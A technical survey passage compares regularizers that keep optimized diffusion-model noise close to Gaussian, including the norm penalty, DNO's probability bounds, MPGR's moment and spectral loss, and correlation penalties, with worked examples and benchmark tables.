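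*DiffRGD* (Liao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fixes the length of the noise during sampling, where each step draws the next noisy image from a Gaussian distribution around a mean that the network predicts. Because the length and direction of a Gaussian vector are independent, the method can draw a length from the chi distribution at each step, hold it fixed, and optimize only the direction. This preserves the natural spread of lengths, which restricting the noise to a sphere of radius √d removes. At d = 16,384 the spread is only about half a percent of the length, so the difference is unlikely to be visible in images.

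The method keeps the length of the optimized sample consistent with the original Gaussian distribution, but not its direction, although it is presented as keeping the whole sample in distribution. The direction of a Gaussian vector is uniformly distributed over the sphere, and the optimization is meant to prefer some directions to others.

### Soft or hard

The best comparison of the two approaches comes from image reconstruction. FANO, the method that Han and Wang propose against excess length, keeps the previous layer's estimate fixed and searches only over the noise e that the method adds to it. It splits this noise into a direction u, a vector of length √(d − 1), and a number r that multiplies it. Both start afresh in every layer, u as a random direction and r at 1. Spherical Adam updates u, and ordinary Adam updates r under the penalty

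Φ(r) = (d − 1)/2 · (r² − 1 − 2 log r)

The search minimises F + λΦ, where F is the squared error of the measurement and Φ is the norm regularizer in different units, with its sign reversed and its minimum shifted to zero. With this penalty, r stayed near 1 on the two tasks where SITCOM's noise had grown to more than twice the correct length, and the reconstructions kept improving through the last layer.

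Han and Wang also prove a limit on how far the length can move. For any direction, the best r satisfies

|r − 1| ≤ √(2F₁/(λ(d − 1)))

where F₁ is the measurement error at r = 1. The argument is short. At the best r, the weighted penalty cannot exceed F₁, or r = 1 would have been the better choice. The penalty is also at least (d − 1)(r − 1)²/2, and combining the two gives the bound.

The bound can be very loose. For HDR, the task of restoring a cut-off brightness range, Han and Wang set λ to 0.0015. Their images have 196,608 values and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the search stops when F reaches about 0.05² × 196,608 = 492. Even with F₁ that low, the bound allows r to reach 2.8, roughly as far as SITCOM's noise had drifted. With λ = 1, it would allow a deviation of only 7%. In the experiments, r stayed near 1 on these tasks, but the theorem does not guarantee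 it.

A second result favours the soft version. If the measurement error changes with r at r = 1, some other length gives a lower value of F + λΦ, and a search on the sphere cannot reach that length. A lower objective does not guarantee a better image, though, since SITCOM's measurement error was still falling in the layers where its reconstructions got worse.

The ablation gives more direct evidence. On 100 face photographs, Han and Wang compared FANO with a hard version that fixes r at 1 and a version that applies the soft penalty but updates e as a whole with ordinary Adam. The table gives the average closeness to the true image in decibels.

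| Version | HDR | Nonlinear deblurring |
|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty, separate updates of length and direction | 29.88 | 30.83 |
| Soft penalty, ordinary Adam | 29.18 | 30.80 |
| Length fixed | 29.06 | 30.72 |

On HDR, the soft version beats the hard one by 0.82 decibels, but most of that lead depends on the separate updates. The method in the middle row is the most similar to ReNO's regularizer, and it beats the fixed length by only 0.12 decibels.

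HDR is also the exception among the eight tasks that Han and Wang ran on each of two image collections. On the second collection, the soft version led by 0.52 decibels on HDR. In the other 14 comparisons, the two versions differed by at most 0.23 decibels; the soft version led in seven, the hard version led in six, and one was a tie. On two of the tasks, enlarging small images and filling in a missing square, the soft version had a weight of 0, which left the length of the noise vector free. Han and Wang suggest that a strongly nonlinear measurement like HDR needs some freedom in the length. When they raised the weight to 0.1 or more on 30 of the faces, HDR lost at least 0.41 decibels, while the results for filling in missing pixels barely changed.

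This is only weak support for using the soft version in reward optimization. A measurement ties the search to a true image, so extra freedom may help find it. A reward model provides no such tie, and the search could use that freedom to raise the score with unusual noise. The hard version has no weight to tune and cannot conflict with the learning rate. Han and Wang themselves recommend it where tuning is undesirable, and it seems the better default when the reward is learned.

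### Scores for the three test vectors

In the next table, the cost is how far K falls below its peak, before any weighting. The table also includes an ordinary draw for comparison.

| Vector | Length | Cost | After rescaling to length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | 128, give or take 0.71 | 0.5 on average | Almost unchanged |
| Zero vector | 0 | Infinite | Undefined |
| Shifted draw | 128.6 | 0.9 on average | Shift falls from 0.1 to 0.0995 |
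| Checkerboard | 128 | 0.00002 | Unchanged |

The norm regularizer excludes the zero vector and pushes nearby vectors strongly outwards. Rescaling is undefined at the zero vector, which has no direction, but a search that starts from a sample from the noise distribution and rescales after every step will not reach it.

At ReNO's weight, the penalty for the shifted draw is only 0.004 points of R larger than for an ordinary one, but the average of its values is 0.1, about 13 standard deviations from the expected 0. Rescaling multiplies every value by 0.995, which barely reduces that error.

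The checkerboard scores better than nearly every true draw because its length is almost exactly at the peak. The regularizer's gradient there is −z/16,384, which is negligible. A spherical search could also start at or reach the checkerboard without any correction.

### Drift along the sphere

Fixing the length removes one of the search's 16,384 dimensions. This stops Adam's steps from inflating the vector and so prevents the kind of damage that Han and Wang could partly undo by rescaling. The search can still move in the other 16,383 dimensions, and any pattern in a noise vector depends only on the vector's direction.

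ReNO may already use this freedom. Eyring and colleagues found that optimized images for the same prompt differed more from one another than ordinary ones did, which was a welcome effect. They hypothesize that ReNO adds structure to the noise and moves its mean away from zero. The norm regularizer would do almost nothing to prevent such a change, as the shifted draw shows.

In a more drastic example, Jia and colleagues used a three-step generator trained only on pictures of bedrooms to reconstruct a photograph of a face with most of its pixels missing. AdamSphere kept the noise at length √d for all 1,000 iterations. The early images looked like bedrooms, with straight edges and box-like shapes, but these features faded and the output became an accurate reconstruction of the face.

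A bedroom generator would almost never produce a face from ordinary noise, so the noise vector can have exactly the right length while the image is far out of distribution. The known pixels of the photograph guided this search much more closely than a single reward score could. A reward may therefore never push the noise that far, but a length constraint will not prevent it from doing so.

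## Penalising improbable averages and covariances

A search that keeps the length of z fixed can still raise every noise value together or make neighbouring values correlated. To discourage both, Tang and colleagues designed a regularizer for Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), posted in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It measures how far the averages and covariances of z are from those of a true Gaussian, converts each distance into a bound on its probability, and penalises vectors with low bounds. Later papers call the method Probability-Regularized Noise Optimization (PRNO).

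### From distances to probability bounds

The calculation starts by cutting z into m consecutive pieces z₁, …, zₘ of k numbers each, so that d = mk. If z is a Gaussian draw, the pieces are independent draws from a k-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose mean is the zero vector and whose covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. Two distances measure the departure from these values:

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖

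M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

M₁ is the length of the average piece. Each diagonal entry of the matrix in M₂ is the average square of the values at one position, minus 1. Each other entry is the average product of the values at two different positions. The matrix's size is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

Even a true draw has distances slightly above zero. Two concentration inequalities from Martin Wainwright's textbook on high-dimensional statistics limit how often chance alone produces a distance larger than M:

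Pr[M₁ > M] ≤ p₁(M) = min{2 exp(−mM²/(2k)), 1}

Pr[M₂ > M] ≤ p₂(M) = min{2 exp(−mδ²/2), 1}, with δ = max{√(1 + M) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}

The term √(k/m) allows for ordinary sampling error in the covariance, so only the excess δ lowers the bound.

Tang and colleagues print the outer "min" in both formulas as "max", which must be a typo. With "max", neither bound could fall below 1, so the penalty would be constant for the vectors it is meant to correct.

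Because the bounds are capped at 1, they have no effect on most ordinary noise. For d = 16,384 and k = 2, there are 8,192 pieces. The first bound stays at 1 until M₁ exceeds 0.018, and the second until M₂ exceeds 0.058. A quarter of true draws exceed the first threshold, and about one in 700 exceeds the second. Below these thresholds, the logarithm of each bound is 0 and has no gradient. The norm regularizer, by contrast, pulls every vector towards a single best length.

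### Shuffling and the objective

Consecutive pairs compare each value with only one neighbour. But reordering the entries of a Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution, so the inequalities hold for any order chosen in advance. Tang and colleagues therefore apply the test to many random orders. If Π₁ to Π_q are random permutations, their indicator is the lowest bound found in any of them:

P(z) = min over i of {p₁(M₁(Πᵢz)), p₂(M₂(Πᵢz))}

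They use q = 100. They call a vector improbable if both of its bounds are low, but under their formula one low bound is enough. The formula is the better rule because the zero vector has a perfect average, so a test that required both bounds to be low would accept it.

P(z) is the lowest of 200 bounds, so it is not a bound on the probability of z. With k = 2, a true draw typically has a P(z) of around 0.3, because at least one of the 100 shuffles usually produces a slightly uneven split. Anyone using P(z) as a warning should compare it with its values on fresh draws.

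For the search itself, the regularizer averages the log bounds instead of taking the minimum, because the average is smoother. The search maximises

r(G(z, p)) + γ E_Π[log p₁(M₁(Πz)) + log p₂(M₂(Πz))]

where γ is the weight of the penalty and E_Π is the average over permutations. Each step estimates this average from 100 new random permutations. Code should compute the logarithms directly from the exponents, since some of the bounds are too small for a computer's usual number format and would round to zero.

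### Scores for the three test vectors

The table shows the test results for the three vectors from the earlier sections, with d = 16,384 and k = 2. "In order" means consecutive pairs along the rows of each channel.

| Vector | M₁ | Bound p₁ | M₂ | Bound p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | about 0.016 | usually 1 | about 0.02 | 1 |
| Zero vector | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸³ |
| Shifted draw | 0.14 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 0.03 | 1 |
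| Checkerboard, in order | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸³ |
| Checkerboard, shuffled | about 0.01 | usually 1 | about 0.01 | 1 |

The shifted draw, which the norm regularizer barely penalised, now fails clearly. Its average piece is (0.1, 0.1), so M₁² = 0.02, and the exponent is 8,192 × 0.02 / 4 = 41. The bound is far from tight. For k = 2, the exact probability of an average at least this large is exp(−mM₁²/2), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁶.

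The penalty also corrects the shift directly, because its gradient lowers every value by the same amount, 0.05 before multiplication by γ and the step size. Rescaling the vector, by contrast, barely changes the shift.

The zero vector fails on covariance because its average squares are 0 instead of 1. The penalty therefore still limits length, but more loosely than before. In a typical shuffle, a vector has to reach a length of about 131, about four standard deviations above the expected length, before p₂ falls below 1.

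Whether the checkerboard passes depends on the order of its entries. In the original order, every pair is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the average product within pairs is −1 instead of 0, and the vector fails as badly as the zero vector. After a random shuffle, about half the pairs have equal signs, so the average product is 0, give or take 0.011. The average squares are still exactly 1, so the shuffled checkerboard passes by a wider margin than a true draw.

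### What shuffling hides

Shuffling removes the arrangement of the values, which distinguishes the checkerboard from true noise. Averaged over all permutations, the regularizer depends only on which values z contains, not on their positions. Sorting a true draw from lowest value to highest would turn the noise into a smooth ramp but leave the average penalty unchanged.

Random shuffling defeats most of the purpose of the covariance test. After a shuffle, the expected product of two paired values is the average product over all pairs of positions in z, which equals (da² − s)/(d − 1), where a is the mean of the values and s is the mean of their squares. It therefore depends only on the mean and norm of z, however strongly neighbouring values are correlated.

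A Gaussian vector should pass the test in any order, but an order can expose a pattern only if it repeatedly pairs positions that the pattern links, and 100 random orders practically never do. Including the original order among the permutations would catch the checkerboard. Orders that pair vertical neighbours, or the same position in two channels, would catch other patterns.

Hwang and colleagues tested the regularizer on a checkerboard with FLUX, without any reward. It brought the values and the spectrum closer to those of Gaussian noise, but the noise still had visible structure and the resulting picture of a guitar had unnatural textures. This is still more improvement than the averaged formula would predict. The improvement may come from the random shuffles, each of which can push individual values up or down and so blur the pattern, or from an implementation that also tests the original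 order. Their own regularizer also pushes the covariance toward the identity, but it uses the power spectrum and needs less computation.

The formula also only partly explains why Tang and colleagues report a low P(z) for noise made of four copies of the same quarter. Repetition doubles the typical error in the mean, which makes a low bound more likely. But a random shuffle almost never pairs a value with its own copy, so the test can't detect the repetition directly.

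Tang and colleagues advise against pieces of size k = 1, because pieces of one number can only be used to check the mean and variance of z. The checkerboard has mean 0 and variance 1, so its values would pass in any order. A large k leaves few pieces, which makes the inequalities less precise. They settled on k = 2 after comparing k = 1, 2, 10 and 100 in one of the experiments below. In that experiment, k = 2 and k = 10 did better than k = 1, and k = 100 did poorly.

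A short calculation reproduces the failure of k = 100. If every value shifts by c, the exponent in p₁ is dc²/(2k), so larger pieces weaken the penalty in proportion. For the shifted draw, k = 100 gives a bound of about 0.9, which is almost no penalty.

The weakness of k = 1 is harder to explain. Tang and colleagues attribute it to the missing covariances, but shuffled pairs also contain little information about covariances, and k = 1 penalises a uniform shift twice as strongly as k = 2.

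### Brightness and darkness

Tang and colleagues first tested the regularizer in the experiments that rewarded brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. They optimized all the noise of a 50-step stochastic sampler, with γ = 1, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds.

With the regularizer, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout the search, as measured by CLIP score and by an image-text matching score from a larger multimodal model. A slower search would by itself keep images closer to their starting point, so comparing images with almost the same reward is more informative. In such examples for "black rabbit" and "white chicken", the animal was more likely to have the wrong colour without the regularizer. However, these pairs were selected, and the paper gives no average for images matched by reward.

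The test probably suits this regularizer unusually well, because a reward for overall brightness can push many noise values in the same direction, and the regularizer detects a shift in the mean better than any other departure. With 50 noise vectors of 16,384 values each, an average shift of only 0.005 lowers p₁ to 1%. At the learning rate of 0.01, Adam can move a value by twice that in one step, which helps explain why P(z) was close to zero after 20 steps in the "black duck" example.

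As with length, testing all the noise together can miss drift in the separate vectors. If half of the 50 vectors shift up by 0.05 and the other half shift down by 0.05, each vector's mean is more than six standard deviations from 0, but the shifts cancel in the pooled mean. The mean square rises by only 0.0025, which is usually too little to lower p₂.

Some of the regularized images had purely white or black backgrounds, and so satisfied both the reward and the prompt. Tang and colleagues consider this remarkable because earlier work had obtained such backgrounds only by fine-tuning the model with Offset Noise, a technique that adds a random constant to each channel of the training noise.

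If ordinary sampling practically never produces these backgrounds, the regularizer failed to keep the images in distribution, even though they match the prompt. The effect was welcome here, but the penalty doesn't distinguish welcome departures from harmful ones. *MIRA* (2025), which constrains the generated image rather than the noise, argues more generally that staying close in noise space doesn't guarantee staying close in image space.

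In the darkness test, Tang and colleagues compared four values of the regularization weight γ and found that larger values slowed the search but kept images closer to the prompt. They recommend tuning γ for each reward and type of prompt by running a few steps on a few samples. The number of permutations per step made little difference once it was large enough.

### Rewards based on human preferences

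The regularizer mattered less for rewards trained on human judgements. Tang and colleagues optimized Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time, using the other two as held-out rewards. Without the regularizer, P(z) fell much more slowly than in the brightness tests. They reduced γ to 0.1 for these rewards because they expected less drift.

With the regularizer, P(z) stayed stable and the held-out rewards improved. This was clearest when Aesthetic Score was the target. The regularizer did not significantly change how fast that score rose, but it kept HPSv2 and PickScore from declining during the search. Both are built on CLIP, though, so they are not independent checks.

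The effective strength of a given γ depends on the reward's scale. At γ = 0.1, the penalty for the shifted draw at d = 16,384 is about 4 points. That is roughly what PickScore gains in a five-minute search, but almost 90 times the gain in HPSv2, whose scale is much smaller. Once the noise leaves the region where both bounds equal 1, the penalty can therefore dominate a search on HPSv2 but constrain one on PickScore much less.

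The next table gives the average target reward of regularized searches, measured on a single A800 GPU. Each column comes from a separate search for that column's reward.

| Time per image | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, no search | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
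| 10 minutes | 10.68 | 0.354 | 25.16 |

After ten minutes, the search outscored AlignProp, which fine-tunes the model's weights with reward gradients for about 12 hours. AlignProp reached 8.94 on Aesthetic Score and 0.330 on HPSv2.

But an average Aesthetic Score of 10.68 is also suspicious. The network that computes this score was trained on human ratings from 1 to 10, so the search pushed its output above any rating a person could have given. The regularizer was active in these runs. The excess could come from a reward shortcut, from drift that the shuffled test misses, or from both.

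## Matching moments and the frequency spectrum

DNO's penalty compares values only within small pieces, whereas a frequency spectrum contains the correlation at every distance. Hwang and colleagues combine a loss on the spectrum with a simpler loss on the values. Later work calls the combined loss MPGR, after the moments and power spectrum it matches.

### Moments of the values

The n-th moment of a set of values is the average of their n-th powers. For a standard Gaussian, every odd moment is 0, and the even ones are 1, 3, 15 and so on. Hwang and colleagues prove that only the standard Gaussian has this complete list of moments. Their moment loss penalises the error in one of them:

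Lₙ(z) = | |(1/d) Σ zᵢⁿ|^(1/n) − μₙ^(1/n) |

where μₙ is the correct moment. The n-th root puts every moment on the scale of the values themselves. L₁ is therefore the size of the mean, and L₂ equals |‖z‖/√d − 1|, the relative error in the length.

Three older penalties turn out to be close relatives. For large d, the norm regularizer has practically the same target as L₂. The KL penalty, borrowed from a type of network called a variational autoencoder, measures how far a Gaussian with the mean a and variance σ² of the entries is from a standard one:

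KL(z) = ½ (a² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

It reaches 0 exactly when L₁ and L₂ do. The kurtosis penalty, which corresponds to the fourth moment, shifts and rescales the values to mean 0 and variance 1, averages their fourth powers, and squares the difference from 3. Because of the shift and rescaling, it doesn't detect errors in the mean or the length, so multiplying an ordinary draw by ten leaves the penalty unchanged.

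All of these penalties depend only on which values z contains, so none of them can detect a pattern in the arrangement.

### The spectrum of white noise

To detect patterns, Hwang and colleagues treat z as one long sequence and compute its Fourier coefficients:

ẑₖ = (1/√d) Σ zₙ e^(−2πikn/d)

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its real part is a sum of Gaussian values weighted by a cosine wave, and its imaginary part is the same sum weighted by a sine wave. The squares of both waves average ½, so for white noise the two parts are independent Gaussians with variance ½. The magnitude r = |ẑₖ| then has the density 2r·exp(−r²). Its most likely value is 1/√2 (0.707), its mean is √π/2 (0.886), and its standard deviation is 0.46. The only two exceptions are the coefficients of the constant wave and the fastest alternation, which have no imaginary part.

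The correlation between values ℓ positions apart, with the ends of the sequence joined, follows from the squared magnitudes:

C(ℓ) = (1/d) Σ |ẑₖ|² e^(2πikℓ/d)

If every squared magnitude is 1, the waves in this sum cancel at every distance except ℓ = 0, so no correlation remains at those distances. A peak at one frequency leaves a wave that doesn't cancel, which means z contains a repeating pattern. The spectrum of a single draw is never perfectly flat, so small chance correlations of about 1/√d remain.

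### Why a likelihood for each frequency fails

The norm regularizer maximises the likelihood of the length, so the obvious spectral loss would maximise the likelihood of each magnitude by minimising

Σ [−log(2|ẑₖ|) + |ẑₖ|²]

Hwang and colleagues reject this loss because it drives every magnitude to the most likely value, 0.707, and removes the natural variation. The length of a Gaussian vector varies so little that its most likely value is also typical, but a single magnitude varies by about half its mean. If every magnitude were 0.707, every squared magnitude would be ½ instead of averaging 1, and a vector of length 128 would shrink to 90.5.

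MPGR instead averages the magnitudes over groups B of 16 randomly chosen frequencies and compares each average with a target:

L_power(z) = average over groups of | (1/16) Σ_{k∈B} |ẑₖ| − 0.875 |

The target approximates the exact mean of 0.886. An average of 16 magnitudes has a standard deviation of only 0.12, so a single target suits it much better than it suits an individual magnitude. The magnitudes within a group can still differ.

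The length term even requires the magnitudes to differ. The Fourier transform preserves length, so L₂ is 0 only if the squared magnitudes average 1. If the magnitudes average 0.875, their variance must be 1 − 0.875² = 0.234. That gives a standard deviation of 0.48, close to the 0.46 expected for Gaussian noise.

### The complete loss and its cost

The full regularizer is

L(z) = L₁ + L₂ + 25 L_power

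Hwang and colleagues found that the first two moments were enough in practice once the spectral term was present. They shuffle z at random before applying the loss so that the loss does not depend on the order of z's entries.

MPGR's fast Fourier transform needs on the order of d log d operations, compared with d² for a direct calculation. DNO's penalty needs about dk for pieces of size k. For FLUX, the base-2 logarithm of d is 16, so by these formulas MPGR doesn't need fewer operations than DNO's penalty at k = 4, the default in its released code, which Hwang and colleagues used. Yet they report that 100 steps of the regularizer alone took 0.26 seconds with MPGR and 14.1 seconds with DNO's penalty. Most of this difference probably comes from the many random orders that DNO's penalty tests at every step.

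The saving makes little difference when optimizing noise for a reward, because running the generator and the reward model takes most of the time. In Hwang and Sung's test of 200 steps on FLUX, optimization took 235.5 seconds with MPGR and 255.4 seconds with DNO's penalty, a difference of 8%.

### The link to DNO's covariance test

In their abstract, Hwang and colleagues call the earlier covariance-matching loss equivalent to their spectral loss. The theorem behind this claim is narrower. It states that DNO's covariance distance M₂ is close to 0 for a large number of pieces, under two conditions:

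- The vector comes from a stationary process with mean 0, which means that the correlation between two values depends only on the distance between them and not on their position.
- The Fourier magnitudes independently follow the distribution they have in white noise.

Optimized noise may well violate the first condition, since optimizing for a reward can change the noise that produces the main subject more than the noise that produces the background. A flat spectrum means that correlations average to zero over the whole vector, but positive correlation in one place can cancel negative correlation in another. Shuffling removes this problem by treating all positions alike, but it also hides the patterns that the test was meant to find.

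A low loss falls far short of guaranteeing the second condition, because L_power controls only averages over groups. The condition also can't hold literally, since the Fourier magnitudes of a real-valued vector come in equal pairs.

According to a corollary, lowering L₁ + L_power raises both of DNO's probability bounds. A counterexample at d = 16,384 is an ordinary draw with 0.1 added to every odd position and subtracted from every even one. This pattern leaves L₁ unchanged and affects a single frequency, so it changes the average in only one of 1,024 groups and raises 25 L_power by less than 0.02. But the average pair in the original order becomes (0.1, −0.1), and DNO's bound on the mean falls to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, as it did for the shifted draw. The two penalties are therefore not equivalent, although their aims are related.

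### Scores for the three test vectors

The table gives approximate values for d = 16,384. The total includes the weight of 25.

| Vector | L₁ | L₂ | L_power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.093 | 2.3 |
| Zero vector | 0 | 1 | 0.875 | 22.9 |
| Shifted draw | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.093 | 2.4 |
| Checkerboard, in order | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 21.7 |
| Checkerboard, shuffled | 0 | 0 | 0.093 | 2.3 |

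The shift raises the total by only about 0.1, hardly more than totals vary between ordinary draws. It affects the search more than this suggests because, at every step, the gradient of L₁ lowers all values by the same amount, and these corrections to the mean accumulate. The spectral part of the gradient is about twenty times as long, but it doesn't accumulate in the same way because its direction changes with each shuffle.

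An ordinary draw scores 2.3 rather than 0 because its group averages differ from the target by chance. A total well below 2.3 therefore indicates a spectrum that is too even.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a typical total does not guarantee Gaussian noise. The shuffled checkerboard is one example. A more extreme one is a vector with a single entry of 128 and zeros everywhere else. Its length is correct, its mean is 0.008, and all its Fourier magnitudes equal 1, so its total is 3.1. That is much closer to the total for an ordinary draw than to the total for the zero vector, though the vector looks nothing like noise. A fourth-moment term would detect both examples.

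### What repairs the checkerboard

In their checkerboard test on FLUX, Hwang and colleagues compared DNO's penalty with four other regularizers.

| Regularizer | Steps | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 10,000 | 11.2 s | Strong checkerboard remains |
| Kurtosis | 10,000 | 16.1 s | Strong checkerboard remains |
| Norm | 10,000 | 10.4 s | Strong checkerboard remains |
| DNO's penalty | 100 | 14.1 s | Visible structure, unnatural textures |
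| MPGR | 100 | 0.26 s | Noise-like vector, clean image |

The three penalties on values inevitably fail because their gradient at each position depends only on the value there and on statistics of the whole vector. Positions with equal values therefore receive equal gradients and stay equal. In a perfect checkerboard, the value of each square can change, but the square remains uniform after any number of steps.

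The same argument applies to the average of MPGR's loss over all shuffles, which depends only on the values, not their positions. Shuffling gives most vectors a flat expected spectrum. Apart from the constant wave, the expected squared magnitude at every frequency is almost exactly the variance of the values, which L₁ and L₂ already control. A search that followed the gradient of this average loss could never break up a perfect checkerboard.

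If MPGR shuffles its input at every step, the repair must therefore come from the randomness of the individual shuffles. Each shuffle puts some group averages above the target and others below it by chance. Because the loss uses absolute deviations, a group nearly on target contributes as large a gradient as one far off. Once the shuffle is undone, the corrections are unrelated to the original pattern, so each step adds something close to white noise. L₁ and L₂ hold the mean and length in place, and the added noise gradually replaces the checkerboard. An implementation that sometimes applied the loss in the original order could remove the pattern directly, because the checkerboard scores 21.7 in that order.

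Tests by Chang and colleagues also suggest that MPGR depends on randomness. They ran several regularizers without a reward, starting from checkerboards, encoded images and gradients of Aesthetic Score, each mixed with up to 75% noise. MPGR did very well at a learning rate of 0.1 but much worse at other rates. At 0.1 the vector was still changing a lot between the last two steps, so they conclude that MPGR relied on the optimizer's randomness and had not truly converged. They had to reimplement MPGR from its description and were comparing it with their own regularizer.

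MPGR also worked at a lower learning rate in another test by Chang and colleagues. They mixed the latent of a cake picture with 50% noise and ran 5,000 steps at a rate of 0.05, chosen to keep the noise stable. They merged 4×4 blocks and measured the KL divergence between the distribution of the merged values and a Gaussian. MPGR reduced the divergence from 1.288 to 0.014, about the same as the 0.015 of a random draw, while the norm regularizer left it at 1.329.

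This result doesn't rule out randomness as the cause. In their sweep of learning rates, Chang and colleagues count a run as stable if the mean squared change in the last step is below 0.005, which means a typical change of less than about 0.07 per value. Over 5,000 steps, random changes of 0.07 would add up to about 0.07 × √5,000 ≈ 5 per value, five times the standard deviation of the noise. Even much smaller changes would hide a faint picture.

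Random steps are less effective against a reward than against a checkerboard starting point, because a reward can keep renewing its pattern by pushing in a similar direction at every step. In their reward experiments, Hwang and colleagues rescaled the regularizer's gradient to the size of the reward's and gave it a weight of 2. If the regularizer's steps were entirely random and the reward's direction never changed, 500 steps would move the noise 2 × √500 ≈ 45 reward-step lengths at random and 500 in the reward's direction. Real rewards push less consistently, but the pattern they create can still outgrow the added noise.

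Hwang and Sung found such remnants in noise optimized with MPGR, where some individual frequencies were far stronger than they would be in white noise. Averaging over groups can also hide these frequencies, even without shuffling. A magnitude of 5 occurs in white noise with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, but a group of 16 that contains one still meets the target if the other 15 magnitudes average 0.6.

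### Reward runs on FLUX

Hwang and colleagues compared the regularizers in 500-step searches on one-step FLUX, using Nesterov momentum and clipping the gradient at 0.01. One set of searches optimized Aesthetic Score on prompts naming animals, and the other optimized PickScore on 60 prompts about shapes, textures, spatial relations and similar properties. ImageReward and HPSv2 served as held-out rewards. The results for Aesthetic Score after 500 steps were as follows:

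| Regularizer | Aesthetic Score (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.296 |
| None | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.264 |
| KL | 8.14 | 0.423 | 0.274 |
| Kurtosis | 8.05 | 0.804 | 0.292 |
| Norm | 8.15 | 0.775 | 0.288 |
| DNO's penalty | 8.08 | 0.638 | 0.283 |
| MPGR | 8.44 | 0.840 | 0.293 |

MPGR reached a target score of 8.11 after 400 steps, and the unregularized search reached the same score after 500. At that score, ImageReward was 0.824 with MPGR and 0.346 without a regularizer, so MPGR did more than slow the search down. Its held-out scores also didn't decline steadily. ImageReward rose to 0.880 after 100 steps, fell to 0.754 after 200 and then recovered.

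Hwang and colleagues write that MPGR achieved the highest scores on all metrics and beat the norm regularizer at every stage. Their figures show a small exception after 200 and 300 steps, when the norm regularizer had the higher ImageReward.

The kurtosis penalty's result is harder to explain. The penalty doesn't depend on the mean, the length or any spatial pattern, but it preserved the held-out rewards almost as well as MPGR and better than DNO's penalty. Either the drift that these regularizers measure has little effect on the held-out rewards, or some of the benefit comes from adding a second gradient of fixed relative size, whatever its direction. The reported averages have no error margins, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

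Optimizing for PickScore without a regularizer did not lower the held-out rewards. The PickScore values below are on a scale 100 times smaller than the one used in the figures from Tang and colleagues.

| Regularizer | PickScore (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.225 | 0.483 | 0.275 |
| None | 0.245 | 0.520 | 0.288 |
| KL | 0.246 | 0.413 | 0.288 |
| Kurtosis | 0.246 | 0.532 | 0.286 |
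| Norm | 0.249 | 0.534 | 0.295 |
| DNO's penalty | 0.251 | 0.606 | 0.294 |
| MPGR | 0.255 | 0.590 | 0.303 |

MPGR again reached the highest target score, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to more stable gradients near Gaussian noise. Between steps 200 and 500, its score on one held-out reward, HPSv2, rose from 0.293 to 0.303, while its score on the other, ImageReward, stayed at 0.590. HPSv2 shares its CLIP backbone with PickScore and ImageReward does not, so some of the late HPSv2 gain may reflect that shared backbone more than better pictures.

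## Matching the joint distribution of neighbouring values

MPGR shuffles the noise vector before measuring it, which hides most patterns. Other penalties leave every value in place and compare it with its neighbours. The older ones measure correlation. In 2026, Chang and colleagues at ETH Zürich and DisneyResearch|Studios presented one that measures the whole joint distribution of neighbouring values.

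### Penalties on correlation

The idea comes from StyleGAN2, an image generator that takes a map of random noise at almost every layer. To reconstruct a photograph with it, one can optimize the generator's inputs, including these maps. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) shows that fixing the mean and variance of each map was not enough, because parts of the photograph ended up in the noise. A penalty on correlation prevented this. For a map n, it computes

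(mean of n(x, y) · n(x−1, y))² + (mean of n(x, y) · n(x, y−1))²

and adds the same quantity for coarser copies of the map, down to 8×8 values, as pseudocode in *Spatial Latent Representations in Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Generation* (2023) sets out. At full size, a true draw of 64×64 values scores about 0.0005. The checkerboard scores 2, because the product of any two neighbours is −1.

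*Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (Parmar, Singh and colleagues, 2023) brought the penalty to diffusion models with pix2pix-zero, a method for editing photographs. The method first runs the sampler backwards to find noise that reproduces the photograph. The noise the network predicts along the way is often not white, which makes the photograph harder to edit, so pix2pix-zero corrects each prediction by gradient descent. It uses five iterations per step, according to *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026).

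Parmar and colleagues changed the penalty to compare values a random distance apart, redrawn at every iteration, so that it also acts directly on long-range correlation. They also replaced strict normalization, which made the denoising diverge, with the KL penalty on mean and variance. The benefit for editing was small. The share of successful edits, as measured by CLIP, rose from 32.4% to 35.2% when turning sketches into pastels and by at most 0.4 percentage points on three other tasks.

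*ReNoise* (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) keeps the correlation term but changes the target of the KL term. It adds fresh random noise to the photograph and uses the network's prediction of that noise as the reference. The KL term then compares the prediction being regularized with this reference in small patches, such as 4×4 values. On SDXL-Turbo, adding both terms lowered reconstruction accuracy from 21.5 to 18.4 decibels. A separate correction of the sampler's noise raised it to 22.1.

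For human motion, Karunratanakul and colleagues penalise correlation between consecutive frames of the noise, both at the original frame rate and as the rate is repeatedly halved. In their ablation, the penalty reduced the share of frames with sliding feet from 0.10 to 0.07, close to the 0.08 of real recordings. Jitter fell from 0.40 to 0.33, but real recordings have a jitter of 0.50, so this may not be an improvement. The average error in joint positions grew from 6.8 to 8.7 centimetres, although 200 more steps reduced it to 7.2.

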